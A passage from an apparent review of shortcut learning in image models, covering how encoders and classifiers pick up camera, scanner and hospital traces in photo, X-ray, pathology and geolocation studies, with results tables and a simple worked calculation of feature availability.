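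In *Invisible Shortcuts*, a follow-up by the same group, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examine the training data and argue that encoders learn these traces because the traces help predict the label. In about 40 million web photos with camera data, for instance, photos captioned as football tended to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. An encoder that detects a long lens therefore has a small advantage in matching such photos to their captions.

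The researchers tested this by creating a correlation between JPEG compression and image class. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of photos that used their class's setting. When compression was unrelated to class, a probe could barely recover the setting from the trained encoder. As the correlation grew, the setting became easier to recover and had more influence on classification. Accuracy rose on test photos with the same correlation and fell on ordinary ones, as expected if the encoders were using compression as a shortcut. The encoders also recorded more about the camera's maker and aperture, although the researchers had manipulated only compression, so learning to use one faint trace apparently made them more sensitive to others.

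Stojnić and colleagues repeated the experiment with camera data. They trained encoders on three samples of 6.4 million web photos, in which the link between camera data and caption topic was weaker than usual, normal, or stronger than usual. Camera type influenced retrieval more when the link was stronger, but the probe results were less conclusive.

They also compared two remedies on an encoder trained on ordinary ImageNet photos. One was extra augmentation during training, and the other was a correction layer that transforms the finished embedding. They trained this layer in alternation with a probe for JPEG settings, so that the probe learned to find the setting and the layer learned to hide it.

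| Measure (%) | Standard encoder | Extra augmentation | Correction layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, camera maker (chance 11) | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Probe accuracy, JPEG setting (chance 17) | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 |
| Effect of camera type on retrieval (points) | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Effect of JPEG setting on classification (points) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
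| Accuracy at recognising objects | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 |

Extra augmentation more than halved the effect of camera type on retrieval but lowered the probe's accuracy on makers by only 2.4 points, so an encoder can retain camera information even when that information affects retrieval less. Even with both remedies, the maker could still be identified at well above chance, so they aren't enough for a developer who wants to remove camera information completely. Object recognition accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points.

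The remedies may also help with unfamiliar pictures. The encoder with extra augmentation was right on 30.0% of a set of sketches, compared with 26.4% without it. The correction layer improved many existing encoders on such tests, but it sometimes worsened less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2.

### Surveillance cameras and tissue slides

Both studies come from the same group. Other researchers have found similar behaviour in specialised encoders, although "camera" there includes more than a lens and a sensor.

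In person re-identification, a model has to match pictures of the same person taken by different surveillance cameras. Song, Park and Lee (2025), in *Exploring the Camera Bias of Person Re-identification*, grouped pictures by the similarity of their embeddings and measured how closely the groups matched the cameras, on a scale from 0 to 100. The seven models scored between 7.3 and 17.1 on a dataset that none of them had trained on. Even a perfect grouping by person would have scored 6.4, because some people appeared more often on certain cameras.

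The same researchers then removed much of the camera's contribution. For each camera, they subtracted the average of its embeddings and divided by their standard deviation. On unfamiliar datasets this improved all 12 models they tried. One model's retrieval score (mean average precision, which is 100 if all the right pictures come first) rose from 53.6 to 62.3. Subtracting a single average for all cameras hardly helped in a comparison on another dataset, so the gain came from removing differences between cameras, which is evidence that those differences influence retrieval.

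A surveillance camera stays in one place, however, so its position also affects the background, the lighting and the angle at which people appear. In one test, normalising by body angle instead of camera gave much of the same improvement. Normalising by brightness or sharpness also helped, which suggests that low-level image properties account for some of the bias, but Song and colleagues did not test the effect of the optics separately.

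Pathology encoders, which represent microscope images of tissue, have a similar problem, because they record which hospital an image came from. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten encoders on 2,000 image patches from five medical centres. With the encoder Phikon-v2, a linear probe identified the centre for 99.3% of the patches and the type of cancer for only 83%.

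To test whether this affected diagnoses, De Jong and colleagues traced the neighbours that had led a nearest-neighbour classifier to mislabel patches. If the centre made no difference, about a fifth of these misleading neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This links the errors to the centre, but it is weaker evidence than an intervention would give, because the researchers did not alter the staining or the scanner.

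Kömen, de Jong and colleagues tested 20 pathology encoders in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, probes could identify the medical centre that most patches came from, whichever encoder was used. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that encoders whose embeddings depended more on biology lost less accuracy to shortcuts, although every encoder of image patches still had some patches for which incidental differences outweighed biological ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* is more favourable to recent encoders, some of which have embeddings that reflect biology more than staining or scanner, but it still identifies the scanner as a dominant source of lost accuracy.

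Pathologists can scan the same piece of tissue on several machines, an option photographers rarely have. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) further trains existing encoders on such matched images, using real differences between scanners instead of artificial augmentation.

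## Classifiers that reach the label through the device

The encoders that Ramos and colleagues tested captured information about which camera took a picture, although their developers had no use for it. If a particular camera took most of the training pictures with a particular label, a classifier can use this information to recognise the camera and give the label that usually went with it. Researchers have demonstrated this with phone photos and X-rays.

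### Five phones and two manufacturers

*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) used photos of the undersides of shampoo bottles. The task was to decide which of two manufacturers a bottle came from. The manufacturers use different industrial printers, so their batch codes (two-line serial numbers made of dots) differ very slightly, in ways that even trained experts find hard to see.

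The researchers knew the choice of camera could affect the results, so they collected their 3,090 photos carefully. Four people took the photos in one room under controlled lighting, using five phones: an iPhone, a Huawei, a Samsung, a Redmi and a Vivo. Each person took the same number of photos with each phone and the same number of each manufacturer's bottles, so in the full collection neither the phone nor the photographer is a clue to the manufacturer.

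By leaving out some of the photos, the researchers made three training sets:

- *Balanced*: both manufacturers' bottles, photographed with all five phones.
- *Partial*: both manufacturers' bottles, photographed only with the iPhone and the Samsung.
- *Disjoint*: Manufacturer 1's bottles photographed only with the iPhone or the Samsung, and Manufacturer 2's only with the Huawei or the Redmi.

They trained five types of convolutional network on each set. They tested every network on the same held-back tenth of the collection, in which phone and manufacturer were unrelated.

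| Accuracy at naming the manufacturer (%) | Balanced | Partial | Disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 50.5 |
| ResNet101 | 96.9 | 92.1 | 50.5 |
| InceptionV3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 51.8 |
| AlexNet | 92.9 | 89.3 | 57.3 |
| VGG16 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 55.6 |

Networks trained on the disjoint set did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. A lack of training photos can't explain this, because networks trained on the partial set did well, and the two sets are about the same size, since each keeps four of the ten combinations of phone and manufacturer.

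The ResNet34 trained on the disjoint set sorted photos by phone instead of by the bottle's manufacturer. It answered "Manufacturer 1" for every test photo from the iPhone or the Samsung, and "Manufacturer 2" for nearly every photo from the Huawei or the Redmi. Half of each phone's test photos showed the other manufacturer's bottles, so the network was right about half the time on these four phones. On photos from the Vivo, which was not in the disjoint set, it gave a fairly even mix of both answers and was right 54% of the time. A network that just couldn't make out the print would not have divided its answers by phone.

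By contrast, the ResNet34 trained on the partial set also did well on the three phones that were not in its training data. It had learned the print, which looks much the same whichever phone takes the photo. So the networks relied on the phone only when the training data linked it to the manufacturer.

This was a shortcut rather than overfitting, because the rule would have worked on new photos with the same pairing of phones and manufacturers. A ResNet34 that Jackson and colleagues trained to identify the phone itself was right on 99.9% of test photos. A developer who accidentally collected the disjoint set and held back part of it for testing would probably have seen a near-perfect score.

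The experiment therefore shows that the networks could infer the device from a picture and the label from the device. Because there was only one camera per brand, it does not show that they recognised brands. A network could have learned the traces of that model, or even of that individual phone, and might not have recognised another phone by the same company.

### Which trace the networks used

To find out how the networks recognised the phones, Jackson and colleagues trained them to name the phone and removed possible cues one at a time. There were five phones, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

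| Accuracy at naming the phone (%) | ResNet34 | InceptionV3 | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 99.9 | 99.8 | 94.5 | 97.4 |
| Photos reduced to black and white dots | 22.9 | 27.0 | 21.4 | 38.4 |
| Randomised colour, brightness and contrast | 99.2 | 99.8 | 76.8 | 88.3 |
| Crops of 32 by 32 pixels | 66.5 | 94.8 | 77.0 | 87.2 |
| Trained on left halves, tested on right halves | 99.2 | 99.9 | 81.8 | 85.1 |

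The black and white photos tested whether the networks were using lens distortion. A program made each pixel black or white by comparing it with the average of its surroundings, which removed colour and texture but kept the position of the dots in the batch code. If a lens had bent the picture in a distinctive way, the spacing of the dots would still have shown it. Accuracy fell close to chance for most of the networks, and the researchers concluded that distortion was not the cue. But VGG16 still scored almost twice chance. The photos were also tight crops around the code, and distortion is usually strongest near the edges of the frame, so there may have been little of it to detect.

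Next, the researchers randomised the colours, brightness and contrast during training, so that a phone's typical white balance or saturation could no longer help. ResNet34 and InceptionV3 performed about the same as before, and training on greyscale photos gave similar results. The greyscale results are also evidence against colour fringes as the cue, because the fringes should disappear in a greyscale photo.

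The networks didn't need the whole picture. InceptionV3 could still name the phone 94.8% of the time from a crop of 32 by 32 pixels, about a thousandth of the area of the original 1,024 by 1,024 photo. On average, the crop's position in the photo made no difference. Even patches of blank plastic were often enough, which is further evidence against fringes, since fringes appear at the edges of objects.

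That left fine texture, which could come from the sensor's fingerprint or from the phone's software. Two results suggest that the networks used traces of the software. ResNet34 learned from the left halves of the photos and identified the phone correctly in 99.2% of the right halves. It should have failed on those if it had learned the fingerprint, which is different in every part of the sensor. AlexNet and VGG16 also recognised the phones from photos shrunk to 224 pixels, in which the fingerprint should be undetectable.

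Jackson and colleagues infer by elimination that the most likely source is the phones' own image processing, such as sharpening, filtering or compression. They would need full knowledge of the cameras to be sure.

They also computed the smallest changes to a photo that would switch a ResNet34's answer from Manufacturer 2 to Manufacturer 1. For the network trained on the balanced set, the changes were concentrated on the batch code and other visible features of the bottle, such as a seam in the plastic. For the network trained on the disjoint set, they formed pink and green bands across blank areas. The network with the shortcut evidently responded to parts of the photo that contain no information about the manufacturer.

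These results support the general form of the camera example but not its starting point, lens blur. Jackson and colleagues found evidence against two other lens traces, distortion and colour fringes, but did not test blur separately. Most of their tests might not have ruled it out, because blur affects fine detail all over the picture and remains visible in greyscale. However, blank plastic has very little detail for blur to soften, whereas compression and noise filtering can leave a texture even there. Phones also sharpen pictures after the lens has blurred them, so the softness of the finished photo depends on both the lens and the sharpening. The example would be better supported if it began with the phone's image processing.

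The size of the input may also matter. AlexNet and VGG16, which received photos shrunk from 1,024 to 224 pixels, were the two networks that got noticeably worse at identifying the phone when the colours were random. With less fine detail, they apparently relied more on the phone's treatment of colour, which survives shrinking better. They also depended slightly less on the phone after training on the disjoint set, which the researchers attribute to the loss of detail.

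### Hospitals and X-ray machines

The best-known medical studies of classifiers that infer the label from the device date from 2018 to 2021. The networks they tested are now old, but their methods for measuring the effect of the hospital or scanner are still useful.

The pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues give as an example of a shortcut comes from *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. It measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random X-ray with the disease higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of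 1.

A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower when it was tested on each training hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. This is because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. In the combined data, about 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861.

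A network could easily apply such a rule. One trained to name the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. It didn't depend on the metal tokens in the scans. Of the 49 regions in each X-ray, about 36 on average were each enough alone to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate was always 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. They trained a network on each sample:

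| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH (%) | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 / 0.1 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 / 9 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 / 9.9 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in rates grew, the network scored better in an ordinary test and worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because the data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia (the 0.641 could plausibly be anything from 0.55 to 0.73), but the gap between the two columns is clear in every unbalanced sample and absent in the balanced one. Because the researchers controlled the link between hospital and disease, this is much stronger evidence than the drop in Indiana alone, which could have had other causes.

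Hospitals differ in more than their equipment, but Zech and colleagues also found a case closer to the camera example within a single hospital, Mount Sinai. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 tests. The researchers then looked through the images and discovered that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The Fujifilm images also had inverted colours and distinctive lettering. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the pneumonia classifier could have used the scanner's brand to help predict the diagnosis, although the researchers did not show that it did.

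*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examined scanners more directly, using 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. A network pre-trained on everyday pictures turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. Although the network had not yet been trained on any hospital data, the scanner accounted for more of the variation in these numbers than anything else the researchers examined, much as the general-purpose encoders had recorded the camera.

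The researchers then used the X-rays to predict fracture and 19 other variables, including the patient's age, the day of the week and the time staff took to interpret the image. All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model and 0.98 for its brand, but only 0.78 for fracture.

To see how much of that 0.78 came from the bone, Badgeley and colleagues changed the comparison group. They kept the 207 test X-rays with fractures and chose X-rays without fractures that resembled them in other respects:

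| How the X-rays without fractures were similar | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Not matched (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, such as a recent fall | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables, such as the scanner | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the classifier did no better than chance. Its earlier performance had come mainly from recognising the kinds of patient and hospital procedures associated with fractures. The study doesn't isolate the scanner's effect, because the last step matched the scanner together with the department, the urgency of the order and other details of care. Still, the drop from 0.67 to 0.52 shows that hospital variables mattered in addition to patient characteristics.

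The researchers ran the same kind of test on an earlier hip fracture classifier by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. The test was less demanding because they had fewer variables to match, but a classifier that still did this well is unlikely to have depended much on those variables.

The problem became more extreme during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many developers trained classifiers on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Every difference between the sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. These datasets had the same structure as the disjoint set in the shampoo experiment, but by accident and on a larger scale. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, collected from scientific publications and websites,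 and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. A network trained on part of it did well on the rest but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues then used attribution maps to look for causes and tested them by editing the images. Many X-rays carry a marker for the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 became about a million times higher for the negative X-ray and almost 300 times lower for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The researchers also moved a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they appeared more often in the positive X-rays, and the estimated odds rose about 700-fold. These were edits to single images,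 so the exact size of each change means little, but they show that both the marker and the patient's position influenced the output. The intermediate variable here was the source of the X-ray, which includes more than the scanner.

Collecting both groups from the same region did not solve the problem. The researchers trained another network on positive and negative X-rays from the Valencia area, and it also did much worse elsewhere. Even a good result at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts, because some also work at other hospitals. For instance, a network may recognise a patient's sex equally well everywhere, and if one sex is more often infected, the network could use sex to help predict infection at any hospital.

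### Knees, beer and refried beans

In all these cases, an X-ray could in principle reveal the disease. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling chose labels that seemed absurd to look for in an X-ray. In a paper of December 2024, they trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease, and numbered more than 25,000, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The networks were ResNet18s, a small, standard type. Their AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Medical Independent (2025).

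The researchers don't believe that diet leaves a mark on the knee. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from their employer, Dartmouth Health, mentions that networks exploit information such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. This would explain the result if the equipment indicates the clinic and the clinic indicates local eating habits. The patient's sex or build might also explain it, since both affect how a knee looks and may correlate with drinking beer. An AUC of 0.63 is a weak prediction, which slight regional or personal differences could produce.

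The networks could even predict the year in which an X-ray was taken. The researchers' attempts to remove such cues were only marginally successful, because when they prevented a network from using one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. A developer who corrects for the scanner may therefore find that the network relies on a different cue instead.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 commentary, discusses the knee study alongside the observation that convolutional networks can find patterns in random numbers. Relying on such patterns is overfitting, which is a different problem from the one in the knee study. Hill and his colleagues say their results were not due to chance, which makes them examples of shortcut learning.

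Medical researchers now generally accept that these shortcuts exist, and recent work concentrates on detecting and correcting them. *RoentMod*, published in March 2026, describes a program that makes synthetic changes to chest X-rays for this purpose. The paper lists differences between hospitals, and between care settings within one hospital, as a well-established cause of shortcuts. It still names poor performance on unfamiliar data as a reason few clinics use medical image models. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) describe tools for detecting shortcuts in the embeddings of medical images.

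Shortcuts remain difficult to detect. *Mask of Truth*, from 2025, compared how well networks performed when different parts of medical images were masked. The comparison gave strong evidence that networks relied on irrelevant regions of chest X-rays. It gave no sign of a shortcut on photos of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for glaucoma, but this does not rule one out, because an incidental cue may lie in the same region as the disease. A scanner's texture, for example, covers the whole image.

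### Why training settles on the device

A network trained on the disjoint set could learn the print, the phone or both, because each predicts the manufacturer perfectly. Jackson and colleagues found a likely reason why the network relied on the phone. When they trained a ResNet34 to recognise phones and manufacturers separately, it learned phones even faster.

How quickly a network learns a feature matters because training adjusts the network only to reduce its errors. Once it can label nearly all the training photos from the phone that took them, the remaining error is small, and so are the adjustments that might have taught it to use the print. The first feature to reduce the error can therefore prevent the network from learning another that is just as good.

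*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) shows how extreme this effect can be. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules. The paper measures simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that best separates the classes using a given feature. If a single line separates the positive examples from the negative ones, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four.

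In one experiment, researchers trained networks on images made of two pictures, one above the other. Images in one class combined a handwritten zero with a photo of a car, and images in the other combined a handwritten one with a photo of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, but the digits are much simpler. When the researchers shuffled the digits between test images, so that they no longer matched the class, the networks' performance fell to chance. Shuffling the vehicles made practically no difference, because the networks had ignored them.

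The bias persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. In some of Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, the best rule based on the simple feature was right 95% of the time, while more complex features allowed a perfect score. The networks still relied only on the simple feature, which lowered their accuracy even on ordinary test data. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately manipulated examples helped.

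All of these datasets were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the results hold more widely. It is unclear whether a phone's texture is simpler, in their sense, than the print of a batch code. Both differences are subtle, and Jackson and colleagues point out that it is generally not obvious which task will be harder for a network.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. A feature may be more available because it is stronger, appears in more places, or takes fewer steps of computation to recover.

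A small calculation shows how availability can outweigh predictivity early in training. Suppose that the label *y* is +1 or −1. An intended feature *c* equals the label in 90% of examples and a shortcut feature *s* equals it in 85%, but the shortcut is four times as strong in the input. A simple model computes

output = *w*₁ · *c* + *w*₂ · 4*s*

and both weights start at zero. In the first training step, each weight changes in proportion to the average product of its input and the label. For the intended feature this is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, and for the shortcut it is 4 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 2.80. The shortcut's weight then multiplies an input that is four times as large, so its contribution to the output is 4 × 2.80 = 11.2, compared with 0.80 for the intended feature. After one step, the less reliable feature has 14 times as much influence.

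In a model this simple, further training would correct the imbalance, because the weights with the lowest error give more influence to the intended feature. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased. But adding a single layer of nonlinear units, which nearly all image models contain, produced a lasting preference for the more available feature, and adding more layers increased it. When the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. They also derived such a bias mathematically for wide two-layer networks, under simplifying assumptions.

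In another of their experiments, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. A ResNet18 relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was a somewhat less reliable guide to the class. This may help to explain the shampoo bottle result, because the differences in print are confined to a few dots, while the phone's texture covers the entire photo and a network can find it almost anywhere.

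*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports, however, that a shortcut's availability increases with its predictivity, meaning how closely it follows the label in the training data. The paper's measure of availability can also miss a shortcut that a network learns later than another one. This is consistent with the knee study, in which new cues emerged when Hill and his colleagues suppressed the old ones.

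A network can use the device as a cue even when the device doesn't determine the label. In Zech and colleagues' samples with pneumonia rates of 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, most X-rays from each hospital showed no pneumonia, but the network still used the difference. However, a ninefold difference is large, and the network had only two hospitals to tell apart. If a phone brand is only slightly more common in one country than in another, using it reduces the training error much less, and even a trace that is very easy to detect may have little influence on the answer.

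## Incidental cues in photo geolocation

A geolocation model has plenty of evidence besides the camera, such as road signs, plants and buildings. So even if camera brands predict location to some extent, they may add little to this evidence.

### From a photo to a place

Early systems worked by retrieval. Im2GPS (2008) compared a photo with 6.5 million Flickr photos whose locations were known and returned the location of the closest match. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) treated the task as classification. It divided the earth's surface into cells and trained a convolutional network to predict which cell a photo came from.

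A program drew the cells by starting with six large regions and repeatedly splitting any region with more than 10,000 photos into four. It then dropped every cell with fewer than 50 photos, which left 26,263 cells. The cells are small in cities and large where people take few photos. The network gives each cell a probability, so it can express uncertainty about the location. For a photo of a fjord, a smaller version of the network divided the probability between Norway and New Zealand.

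PlaNet trained on 91 million web photos for two and a half months. On 2.3 million Flickr photos, most of which had few or no cues about their location, it placed 10.1% within 25 km of where they were taken (roughly the right city) and 28.4% within 750 km (roughly the right country).

*PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta et al., 2023) combines classification with retrieval in two models, PIGEON and PIGEOTTO. Both use a CLIP encoder trained further on captions generated from facts about each photo's location, such as its region and climate. A single layer turns the embedding into a score for each geographic cell. The cells follow administrative borders where possible, since road signs and markings often change at a border.

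PlaNet's training treated every wrong cell as equally wrong. Haas and colleagues gave partial credit for nearby cells. The target value for cell *i* is

*y*ᵢ = exp(−(*d*ᵢ − *d*₀) / τ)

where *d*ᵢ is the distance from the photo's true location to the centre of cell *i*, *d*₀ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell, and τ is 75 km for PIGEON. A cell whose centre is 75 km farther away than the correct one has a target of 0.37, and one that is 300 km farther away has a target of 0.02. After scoring the cells, the model compares the photo's embedding with those of training photos in the most likely cells and picks the best match.

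PIGEON was trained on 100,000 locations from Google Street View, with four pictures of each. On 5,000 held-back locations, it named the right country 92.0% of the time and had a median error of 44 km. It also won all six games against a leading professional player of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a Street View scene is. PIGEOTTO, which takes a single photo, was trained on about 4.2 million Flickr photos and 340,000 landmark photos from Wikipedia. On Im2GPS3k, a benchmark of about 3,000 Flickr photos, it placed 72.4% within 750 km of their true location, compared with 48.4% for PlaNet.

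Newer models generate a location instead of choosing from a list. Wei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *X Marks the Spot*, describe one called DIG. It relies on a *location encoder*, a network that turns a latitude and longitude into an embedding, so that places with similar scenery have similar embeddings even if they are far apart. During training, a program mixes the true location's embedding *x* with random noise ε,

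*z* = *t*·*x* + (1 − *t*)·ε

with *t* between 0 and 1, and the network learns to recover *x* from the mixture and the photo. To locate a new photo, DIG starts from pure noise and moves towards a location embedding in 50 steps. A decoder then converts the result into coordinates.

Wei and colleagues compared DIG with earlier methods on OSV-5M, a benchmark with 210,000 street-level test photos:

| Method | Approach | Country right (%) | Region right (%) | City right (%) |
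|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISNs | Classification | 66.8 | 39.4 | 4.2 |
| StreetCLIP | Retrieval | 73.4 | 45.8 | 19.9 |
| RFM | Generates coordinates | 76.2 | 44.2 | 5.4 |
| HierLoc | Retrieval | 82.9 | 55.0 | 23.3 |
| DIG (GeoCLIP version) | Generates a location embedding | 83.4 | 60.1 | 24.6 |

Two other versions of DIG did slightly better on countries or regions but worse on cities. Other systems use vision-language models, some of which search the web or consult maps and explain their guesses in words.

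These scores measure how often a model is right, not which cues it uses. The cues fall into three groups:

- *Content cues* belong to the scene, such as signs, plants, architecture and road markings.
- *Capture cues* come from the equipment, such as the camera, its height above the ground or the vehicle that carries it.
- *Circumstance cues* come from the situation, such as who took the photo and when they posted it.

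Content cues are what most people would expect a geolocation model to use. Capture and circumstance cues are incidental.

### What the scene reveals

Content alone can help locate a photo even when it shows little of the place. In *An Analysis of Human-Centered Geolocation* (2017), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to identify the city from photos of people in everyday outfits, collected from the fashion site Chictopia and from Pinterest. Random guessing among the 12 possible answers (11 cities and "North Europe") would be right 8.3% of the time. In an online survey, 153 people were right 11.9% of the time. Four others, who could look at labelled examples, were right about 21% of the time, and the best network was right 34.8% of the time.

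The researchers then retrained the networks on photos cropped to the person. Accuracy fell by about six points, to 28.8%, so the background helped, but most of the accuracy didn't depend on it. Some of the network's filters responded to bare arms and knees in Los Angeles and Miami, and others to blue clothing in Moscow or greenery in Melbourne. These patterns fit the researchers' idea that climate and fashion differ between cities. But the networks could also have learned to recognize individuals, which would raise accuracy if the same people appeared in both the training and test sets.

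Other evidence comes from photos that lack content cues. Johns, Rounds and Henry (2017), in *Multi-Modal Geolocation Estimation Using Deep Neural Networks*, trained a model similar to PlaNet and used a separate classifier to pick out the outdoor photos. The model placed 46.2% of these within 750 km, compared with 38.7% of all photos. According to the supplement to *PIGEON*, the Street View pictures with the least certain predictions included tunnels, open water, forests, dark places and the insides of buildings, which people also find hard to locate.

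*Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation* (2021) introduced a way to measure how much visual concepts matter to a location estimate. The measure allows large-scale analysis of models that are already trained. But because it relies on recognisable concepts, there is no obvious way to use it for camera traces such as sharpening or sensor noise, which cover the whole picture and belong to no object.

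### Street View equipment

Street View pictures contain capture cues that ordinary photos don't. The camera sits on a vehicle that may be partly visible, and Google has used several generations of cameras. If Google photographed most of a country with one type of vehicle and one generation of camera, the equipment would identify the country.

Experienced GeoGuessr players use such marks, and people often claim that models do too, but the claim about models is best treated as unsourced. PIGEON is the natural place to look for evidence because it was trained only on Street View. Its supplement presents attribution maps for two scenes, one in Canada and one in New Zealand, and reports that the model's attention falls on vegetation, road markings, utility posts and signs, with no mention of the car. Two maps can't rule out that the car matters in other scenes, and an attribution map may not reveal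 a camera trace at all.

Haas and colleagues tried to keep the model from using a related shortcut, which was to link snow with polar latitudes. Snow in a picture may mean that the place is near one of the poles, or only that the car drove through in winter. They therefore added the month to some of the captions on which they trained PIGEON's encoder. They didn't test this measure separately, but the captions about climate, compass direction, month and traffic together reduced the median error from 49.4 km to 44.4 km.

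PIGEON could also name the month in which Google took a picture 45.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing if all 12 months were equally common. Some of this accuracy probably comes from real seasonal changes, such as snow or bare trees. If Google photographed a region within a few weeks, the model could also infer the month from cues in the picture and then use the month to help identify the region.

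PIGEOTTO provides better evidence on how much a model depends on Street View equipment. Its geolocation training included no Street View pictures, so it had little chance to learn which vehicles or cameras go with which countries. Yet on GWS15k, a benchmark made entirely of Street View pictures, it placed 65.7% of them within 750 km of their true location, compared with 26.9% for the previous best model. Most of that accuracy must therefore come from cues that Street View shares with ordinary photos, unless CLIP's training data included many Street View pictures with place names.

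A version of PIGEON that received one picture instead of four placed 82.8% of pictures in its own Street View test set within 750 km of their true locations. Some of its advantage over PIGEOTTO may come from the Street View equipment. However, PIGEON had also trained on the same kinds of roads and landscapes that appeared in its test, and the two test sets cover different locations, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the equipment contributed.

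### The hour of posting

Johns and colleagues studied a cue from outside the picture itself, the hour when it was uploaded. They used YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photos that records who uploaded each one and when. They took one random photo per user, so that people who upload a lot would not distort the result, and compared each photo's longitude with its upload hour.

The typical longitude of photos varied with the time of day they were uploaded. Photos uploaded around 01:00 UTC were more likely to come from near the Greenwich meridian (longitude zero) than photos uploaded at 21:00, when locations tended to be farthest from it. A model would therefore need less visual evidence to place a photo near the meridian if it was uploaded at 01:00 rather than 21:00.

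This correlation does not guarantee that the hour would improve an estimate. Johns and colleagues point out that

P(place | hour) ≠ P(place)

is compatible with

P(place | picture, hour) = P(place | picture)

The hour a photo was taken or the brand of the camera may predict the place on its own but add nothing once the model has the picture. For example, even if sales figures proved that brands cluster by country, the brand might add very little when the photo shows a legible Portuguese road sign.

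The researchers trained a second network to test whether the hour adds any information. Its inputs were the first network's ten most likely cells and the hour, weekday and month of the upload.

| Measure | Picture only | Picture and upload time |
|---|---|---|
| Within 25 km (%) | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| Within 200 km (%) | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Within 750 km (%) | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| Within 2,500 km (%) | 56.7 | 60.7 |
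| Median error (km) | 1,627 | 1,262 |

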